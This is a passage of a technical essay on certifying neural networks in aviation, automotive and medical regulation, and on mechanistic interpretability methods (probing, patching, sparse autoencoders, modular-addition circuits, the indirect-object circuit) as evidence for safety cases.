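Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version is a W, in which developers verify the network twice. They first specify the operational domain and the data, train the network and check it on independent test data. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check the converted version. If they change the training because of the first check's results, the test data may no longer be independent, and they may have to collect a new set.

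Learning assurance moves much of the evidence from the code to the data. Developers should be able to trace every data set to its source, check the labels and justify the claim that the examples represent the operational domain. These steps could have stopped the COVID-19 classifiers early, because their positive and negative images came from different sources. EASA also wants an analysis of how much the result changes when developers alter some of the training data or the random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this analysis needs stress tests as well as held-out data.

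One objective is harder to meet. EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between a network's error during development and its error in operation. The concept paper quotes a classical bound of this kind. Write N for the number of training examples, d for the complexity of the type of model (its VC dimension) and δ for the accepted chance that the bound fails. The gap is then less than

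√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

If d is one million, a modest value for a network with millions of weights, and δ is 5%, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about 124 billion training images. EASA concedes that for neural networks such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it suggests bounds that come from a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. A developer who uses them is again relying on the kind of statistical limit that the rule of three gives.

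EASA comes closest to asking for procedure-level diagnosis in its guidance on explainability. It says that explanations for developers and certifiers should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. Developers choose the method, and EASA lists techniques for image networks, such as saliency maps, only as examples. EASA also accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network transparent enough, and it sets separate objectives for the risk that remains when the network's inner workings cannot be explained. A developer could therefore follow the concept paper without recovering the learned procedure.

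EASA compensates by restricting where networks can be used. At first, it will accept networks trained by supervised learning only in components below Levels A and B of the DO-178C scale. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component backs it up, but EASA does not want them to do this inside a machine-learning component until there is more experience.

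### Monitoring the input, the output and the inside

Some of EASA's objectives concern checks during flight. Valentin and colleagues, who studied a vision-based landing system, find three monitoring targets in the concept paper: the network's input, its output and its internal "situation representation".

The text plainly supports the first two. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the operational domain, both in range and in distribution, and whether its outputs stay within their performance limits and reach the specified level of confidence. For example, a landing aid might check that the camera image is bright enough and discard a low-confidence estimate of the runway's position.

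The third target is the researchers' own interpretation. EASA introduces "situation representation" as the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness, to avoid personifying AI. It means the information a system has gathered about its surroundings, its own state and its user, and the processing that lets it anticipate what comes next. The term belongs to the objectives on human-AI teaming, which apply to Level 2B, where the system and a person pursue a common goal and can reassign tasks between them as they go. EASA wants such a system to build a situation representation, share it with the user and propose a better plan when the current one is poor. None of the three objectives that Valentin and colleagues cite mentions monitoring a network's activations, and none would apply to a landing aid that only assists the pilot.

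Valentin and colleagues propose monitoring the vectors that a network computes for each part of an image, as a proxy for its situation representation. This makes engineering sense because the network can give a confident answer for an image inside the operational domain even when it has failed to pick up the features it needs. But an applicant could not cite Issue 02 as requiring such a monitor. EASA describes the whole concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, so even the input and output monitors are for now only what it expects to require.

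### Where the aviation documents stand

By October 2026 EASA had not turned learning assurance into a binding rule. It took a first formal step on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second notice would follow in 2026 for individual fields of aviation. EASA mentioned only the first notice in its September account.

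The concept paper is also changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The consultation closed on 12 August.

Regulators can meanwhile write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has drawn up one, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because it considers the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

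Industry is writing its own process standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The two bodies set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard was not published by the end of that month, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released in June, lists it as still under development. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Applicants can therefore prepare for the standard but cannot yet claim compliance with it. Reports on use cases and on the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

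Training involves chance, but once its weights stop changing, a network can give the same output every time for the same input. EASA's concept paper excludes systems that go on learning in service. EUROCAE justifies a new approach partly by saying that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, are fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for the networks at issue here. The difficulty with these networks is that nobody has a description of the fixed function that training produced.

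### Overarching properties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored a quite different approach. DO-178C prescribes dozens of objectives that suit hand-written code. The *overarching properties* are an attempt to state what all of those objectives are for, so that a developer with a new technology can argue for the same end by other means. Michael Holloway of NASA explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). In slightly simplified form, they are:

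- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The program in the Warsaw accident met the correctness property but not the intent property, because it correctly followed a rule that didn't describe what the crew needed. The forgotten override switch and the X-ray network's sensitivity to markers are both problems of innocuity. A diagnosis could contribute most to this property, because a developer can't argue that the unneeded parts of a network do no harm without knowing what those parts respond to.

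*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) brings the properties into the discussion of certifying airborne machine learning. But the FAA has not replaced DO-178C with them, and a developer who wants to rely on them has to agree on the approach with the regulator for each project. The properties also do not specify how much evidence is enough, which the detailed objectives of DO-178C at least settle by convention.

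### Cars and medical devices

Car makers also distinguish faults in a product from weaknesses in its design. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its software part resembles DO-178C, with traced requirements, reviews and structural coverage, and it highly recommends MC/DC at the most demanding level. But a camera system can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every component works as specified. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second kind of hazard. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations. A learned shortcut fits this category well, because the network has not malfunctioned and the trigger is a scene in which the cue no longer holds.

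ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in vehicles. It covers the AI component's safety requirements, its data, and its monitoring during use, and it calls for developers to assemble an argument that the component is safe enough. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", can be issued faster than a full ISO standard and with less agreement behind it.

Regulators of medical devices put more weight on clinical performance. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Its recommendations include a description of the model and its data, test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, results for relevant subgroups, and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. Guidance from December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can describe planned updates in advance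 so that it need not apply again for each one. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document calls for an account of the network's learned procedure. The subgroup results are still a simple kind of discriminating test. For example, scoring a COVID-19 classifier separately for each hospital would probably expose a network that had learned to recognise hospitals.

### What a diagnosis could supply

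The aviation, automotive and medical documents offer no direct replacement for reading the code. A diagnosis could supply part of what reading the code would provide, and the table below matches each conventional item with its nearest equivalent. These matches are proposals, and no regulator has agreed to accept the items in the middle column in place of those in the left.

Using a diagnosis this way may also require qualifying the tools that produced it. EASA holds that when people rely on an AI-based tool's output in safety-related work without checking it independently, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. An analyst who uses a learned dictionary of features to justify leaving out a test would be relying on a tool in this way.

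| Conventional evidence | Nearest thing a diagnosis could supply | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements traced to code | A description of the learned procedure, with each step linked to a requirement and to the features or circuit that carry it out | Any part of the network that the description leaves out |
| Review of the code | Inspection of features and circuits by people who did not produce the diagnosis | Features with misleading labels, and computation too complicated for a person to follow |
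| Structural coverage (MC/DC) | Interventions that change one feature at a time, and a record of which features the test images activated | Features that nobody has found, and most combinations of the known ones |
| Search for unintended data flow | A search for features that respond to markers, borders or other cues outside the requirements, with a measure of their effect on the output | Cues that nobody thought to look for |
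| Formal proof | A verifier's result for an exact property over a stated region of inputs | Properties that nobody can define exactly, such as the presence of a runway, and inputs outside the region |
| Tests derived from requirements | Discriminating tests aimed at the places where the diagnosis predicts failure | Failures that the diagnosis does not predict, and the statistical limits on any sample |

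## Recovering the procedure from the network

A diagnosis can serve some of the purposes of a code review only after an analyst has found out what the network computes. The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to find this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the analyst breaks the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposals. When a proposal fails, the analyst revises it or divides the network differently. An analyst can also start from a concept, such as the laterality marker, and search for the part of the network that represents it.

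For a single bounded job, it helps to settle the question before opening the network. The steps are then:

1. Fix the task and the set of inputs. For the X-ray classifier, these might be adult chest images from the named hospitals and machines, with one output, the score for COVID-19.
2. List the procedures that could explain the test score. The classifier might follow cloudy patches, the marker, the border or some mixture.
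3. Locate the parts of the network that affect the output on this task.
4. Describe what each of those parts computes.
5. State the whole as an algorithm that predicts the network's output on new inputs, including the ones it will get wrong.

Fixing the inputs and listing the candidates takes time from people who know the job, such as radiologists, but hardly any computing. The list may well be incomplete. In the addition task described below, the procedures that networks used included one that no researcher had described before.

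### Finding the parts that matter

Analysts developed many current methods on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which can be words, word fragments or numbers, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position. The units in an MLP layer are called neurons. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The network uses the final total to compute a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

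*Probing* is the least demanding way to look for a property inside a network. The analyst trains a small classifier on the activations of one layer to predict, say, whether the image contains a marker. This requires labelled examples and little computing, but it does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note a similar limit in attention maps, which show where information may come from but not what it is or whether the output depends on it.

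*Patching* can show that dependence. The analyst runs the network on two matched inputs, such as an X-ray with a marker and the same X-ray without it, then inserts the activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. If the output moves towards that of the run supplying the activations, the component carries information that affects the output. The number of runs needed grows with the number of components. A language model with 32 layers, each containing 32 attention heads and an MLP layer, has 1,056 components. Patching each one at each position of a four-token input takes 4,224 runs for every pair of inputs, and the analyst also has to construct the pairs.

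In *automated circuit discovery*, a program does this search by removing components or connections and keeping those that the behaviour depends on. This saves labour, but the result may be hard to use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that one well-known method works with units as coarse as whole attention heads, while a finer-grained search of ordinary networks gives circuits too large to interpret directly. In either case, somebody still has to work out what the remaining parts compute.

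### Describing what a part computes

In a very small network, such as the toy X-ray classifier with its two weights, an analyst can read the weights directly. This needs no extra model training and leaves little room for misinterpretation, but it takes a skilled analyst a lot of time, and in larger networks single neurons mix several unrelated features. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads do too. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons.

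*Dictionary learning* tries to recover those directions. The analyst collects activations from one layer over a large number of inputs and trains a second network, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a learned list. Each entry, or atom, is a direction dᵢ. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant and the strengths fᵢ are zero or positive. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, commonly λ(f₁ + … + fₘ), which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives simpler descriptions and larger errors.

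Suppose a layer has two neurons but stores three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so its activation alone doesn't show which features are present. Feature strengths of 0, 2 and 0 give the layer activation (−1, 1.73), but so do 1, 3 and 1, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty favours the first description, in which only the second feature is present. This is the right choice if features occur rarely, as the method assumes.

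According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. Their dictionaries can contain millions of atoms, which people or other models then have to label. Barez and colleagues also list several problems with the method: some atoms never activate, some duplicate each other, some split one concept or absorb part of another, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary.

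Analysts follow a computation through a layer with a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse atoms. Circuits built from atoms can still be unwieldy. Gao and colleagues cite one method whose circuits contained thousands of atoms and hundreds of thousands of connections, and another that gives clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. They also warn that such circuits may partly reflect the dictionary instead of the network. So an analyst who finds no marker atom in an X-ray classifier can't conclude that the network ignores markers.

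### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but most of the test sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

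A table of memorised answers could not explain that final score. The network placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles. It did not use an obvious alternative, which was to add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract 113 whenever the total was too large.

Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go around the circle before they return to the start. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

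cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last set of weights computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. Wrapping needs no separate step, because an angle of more than a full turn points the same way as the angle left over after subtracting the full turns.

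On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give

cos(sum) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(sum) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The candidate 1 scores 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

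A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on one circle the runner-up would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. If the 12-hour clock also uses k = 5, the right answer scores 2 and no other candidate scores more than 1, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle tends to be further from it on the other.

Nanda and colleagues recovered all this mainly from the weights and activations. They broke the embedding down into waves of different frequencies and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The neuron activations that feed these patterns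 matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of their variation.

The procedure can be written as a weighted sum of five cosines, which accounts for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits. Removing any of the five frequencies makes the network perform worse, while removing the others does not.

The formula also let the team follow the procedure during training. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network was building the rotation procedure while its test performance barely changed, so an evaluator who watched only the test score would have missed most of this development. Accuracy jumped later, as the network discarded the memorised answers.

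The analysis took much manual work and depended on breaking the network down in the right way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how easily this step can go wrong. It finds a clock in networks that multiply instead of adding. These networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a less readable algorithm. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. When the analysts arranged the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the procedure's trigonometric identities in another kind of network, one that reads and produces images of numbers.

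### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that not every network that masters modular addition uses this procedure. They trained networks on 59 numbers. A standard transformer used the rotation procedure, which they call the clock. A second network had constant attention, meaning that its attention heads could not adjust to the input. It also got every sum right, but it used a different procedure, which they call the pizza.

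The clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb), and attention gives a transformer a way to do this. The pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°, half the 30° angle of the correct answer, 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies at 195°, on the other side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

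The network has to treat the two ends of a line alike. It can do this by doubling the angle, because 15° and 195° both become 30° (195° doubled is 390°, or one full turn plus 30°). Simple neurons can approximate this doubling because they can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The two procedures give candidate c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

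The additional factor in the pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, so the two sums cannot be distinguished on one circle, although their answers differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the factor still drops to about 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

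Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to design two measures for telling the networks apart. In the pizza, the output depends only on the average of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one should have the same effect. The first measure, *gradient symmetry*, is 100% when the effects always match. The pizza's score for the right answer should also depend on the distance between the inputs, while the clock's should not. The second measure, *distance irrelevance*, compares the spread of these scores among pairs the same distance apart with the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance explains nearly all the variation in the scores. The team also removed all but the three main circles from each network's embedding.

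| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

When the team isolated a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy using only that circle fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The intact networks' answers would not have shown any of this, because they were right for every pair.

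The team gradually changed the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that used the clock and networks that used the pizza, though some may have used a mixture of the two. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Networks that do use circles also vary in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

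For narrow deployment, the analyst has to explain only the network that will go into use, even if similar networks do not form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí argue that such variation would practically doom the effort to understand large language models, which is too pessimistic for this case. But the results of Zhong and colleagues do mean that a diagnosis is established only for the weights examined, so a developer who retrains the network, even on the same data, needs to check the diagnosis again.

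### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their procedures can be much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token, and kept only the ones the model completed correctly.

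The team located the relevant parts by patching in activations from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =" and measuring how far the model's answer shifted. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. Probes supported this, recovering the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

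The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

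An invented example shows how such rules can combine. To compute 226 − 68, a model uses four rules that each add one point to a set of numbers: those from 150 to 180, even numbers, those ending in 8, and those from 140 to 165. Then 158 gets four points and every other number gets at most three, although no single rule picks out 158. If the last rule does not respond to this prompt, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model's answer may be wrong by 10 or 20.

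Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covered by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer, and many rules did not respond to every prompt they should have covered. Checkpoints from the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, showed that the rules developed gradually, with no sign that a different algorithm had come first.

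Later work complicates this account. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, represent numbers on a helix and add them by a version of the clock. Researchers at Anthropic found that same year that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, with one estimating the size of the total and another working out its last digit. These findings may partly describe the same thing at different levels, because last digits repeat every ten numbers and so can be represented as positions on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues had already treated earlier evidence of periodic features as one part of a wider mechanism. They also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

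If a model relies on a patchwork, its errors are harder to predict. The pizza formula identifies the difficult sums in advance, since their inputs lie nearly opposite each other. With a patchwork, the analyst has to add up the contributions of many neurons for each prompt. When Nikankin and colleagues investigated why some prompts fail, they found that the failed prompts had slightly more relevant neurons, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support. The difference in support was small and held only on average, so it would not reliably identify which sums the model gets wrong.

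For a bounded job, finding a patchwork is a reason not to extend a good test result to kinds of input that the test left out. It may also be a reason to narrow the job until every input can be tested. For example, about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers have a total of at most 1,000, and a developer could test all of them in one fixed wording. If users can phrase the question freely, it is safer to have the model pass the numbers to a calculator.

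### Networks trained to be easier to read

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterward. Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, did this in November 2025 with small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections, which made it harder for a concept to be spread over many neurons.

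The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

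The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

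A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the researchers used it to predict errors. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list, so the circuit does not really count brackets.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.20, and the model correctly closes both. If the inner list grows until there are 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can do the opposite and push a simple list over the threshold. Gao and colleagues tried both changes on the full model, and it failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness uncovered by the diagnosis was not limited to sparse networks.

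The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about one person-day on each. Even in these models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other work. The bracket circuit's six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so tracing the circuit without knowing the task in advance would probably have been difficult.

Making a model sparser, by setting more of a fixed number of weights to zero, gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Llama3-8B has hundreds of times more. They do not expect the method to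 produce a readable frontier model, and suggest aiming for one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A bounded job may need much less capability than that, which makes the extra computing easier to accept.

A July 2026 successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense comparison model. This could help an analyst check part of the network without first choosing a task, but explaining each weight does not yet explain how thousands of them work together.

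Developers might be able to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment with the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues propose building such a sparse model for one narrow but important set of inputs, which would need less computing and could support a safety case. The developer would also need evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way on those inputs, because it would deploy the dense one.

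## Checking that the network really uses the recovered procedure

After an analyst has written down a learned procedure, someone has to check that the network carries it out, because a wrong account can fit every example the analyst looked at. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. To translate "the doctor" into Spanish, the model has to choose a gender. An analyst finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el" and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men, in which case it is no evidence of bias. Both explanations fit all of the training text, so telling them apart requires text about a female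 doctor or a man in another job.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two published accounts of how the same model does the same task. Both seemed valid, but the mechanisms they describe contradict each other.

### A circuit for names

Much of the work on checking such accounts uses one example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The team studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The team measured the right name's lead, meaning its logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 such sentences, the lead averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

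Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these steps to groups of attention heads. *Duplicate-token heads* and *induction heads* detect that "John" has occurred before. *Inhibition heads* use that signal to make the *name-mover heads* attend less to "John", and the name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes three other groups, for a total of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

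### Swapping one activation

Part of this account can be tested by itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and not which name it was. The test goes as follows, with sentences made up for illustration:

1. Take the original sentence, in which the repeated name, John, comes second in the opening clause.
2. Choose two partners. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" puts the repeated name first. "When Susan and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" keeps it second but changes the names.
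3. Write down the prediction. Activations from the John-and-Mary sentence should turn the later heads away from the first name, which in the original is Mary, so Mary's lead should shrink. Activations from the Susan-and-Paul sentence should change almost nothing.
4. Run each partner and store the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Then run the original with the stored outputs in place of its own, and let the later layers recompute.
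5. Compare the new lead with the prediction.

Wang and colleagues found that changing the position produced at least 88% of the drop they got by patching the inhibition heads, while changing only the names produced less than 8% of it.

*Causal abstraction* extends such swaps to a whole algorithm. The analyst writes the procedure as a short program with named variables, such as the position of the repeated name, and states which activations hold each variable. The analyst then sets a variable in the program to its value on another input, and replaces the matching activations in the network with those from that input. With the position set to "first", the program outputs "John" for the original sentence, so the network should output "John" too. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the program and the network give the same output.

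In *causal scrubbing*, a resampling test, the analyst replaces activations with ones from inputs that are equivalent under the account, and predicts that the behaviour will stay the same. The Susan-and-Paul swap is a small example. The full test follows every path through the network separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical.

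### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside it by fixing each one at its average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Setting the outputs to zero would be cruder, because later layers may depend on their usual values.

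M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average lead of the right name. M∖K is the model with a set K of heads switched off, and C∖K is the circuit without those heads.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead.

*Completeness* means that nothing outside the circuit contributes. Suppose a network contains two identical parts, either of which can do the job. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but switching that part off makes the circuit fail while the full network still works. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the team could test only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when the team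 picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.

*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit contributes. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that switching off v in addition to K clearly changes the lead. K is needed because another head may otherwise compensate for the loss of v. Every head passed this test, though some accounted for only about 1% of the original lead.

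The need for completeness became clear when Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have looked better on faithfulness alone, despite being less complete. Switching off random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

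An assessor should expect backup routes in other networks too. Suppose an analyst suppresses the marker feature in an X-ray classifier and the output hardly changes. The classifier may not use markers, or it may have a second route that becomes active when the first is blocked.

### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% also depends on how the team switched off the other heads. Miller and colleagues list six choices an analyst must make, such as whether to replace a head's whole output or just one of its connections, and whether to replace it with an average or with a value from another input. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination. When they retested the name circuit with other reasonable choices, its score rose above 100% or fell below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, and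 a negative score means that it favors the wrong one. The setting that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median well above 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a recovery of 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores on single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore score well on average and still match the full model poorly on many individual inputs, so they recommend reporting the worst case as well.

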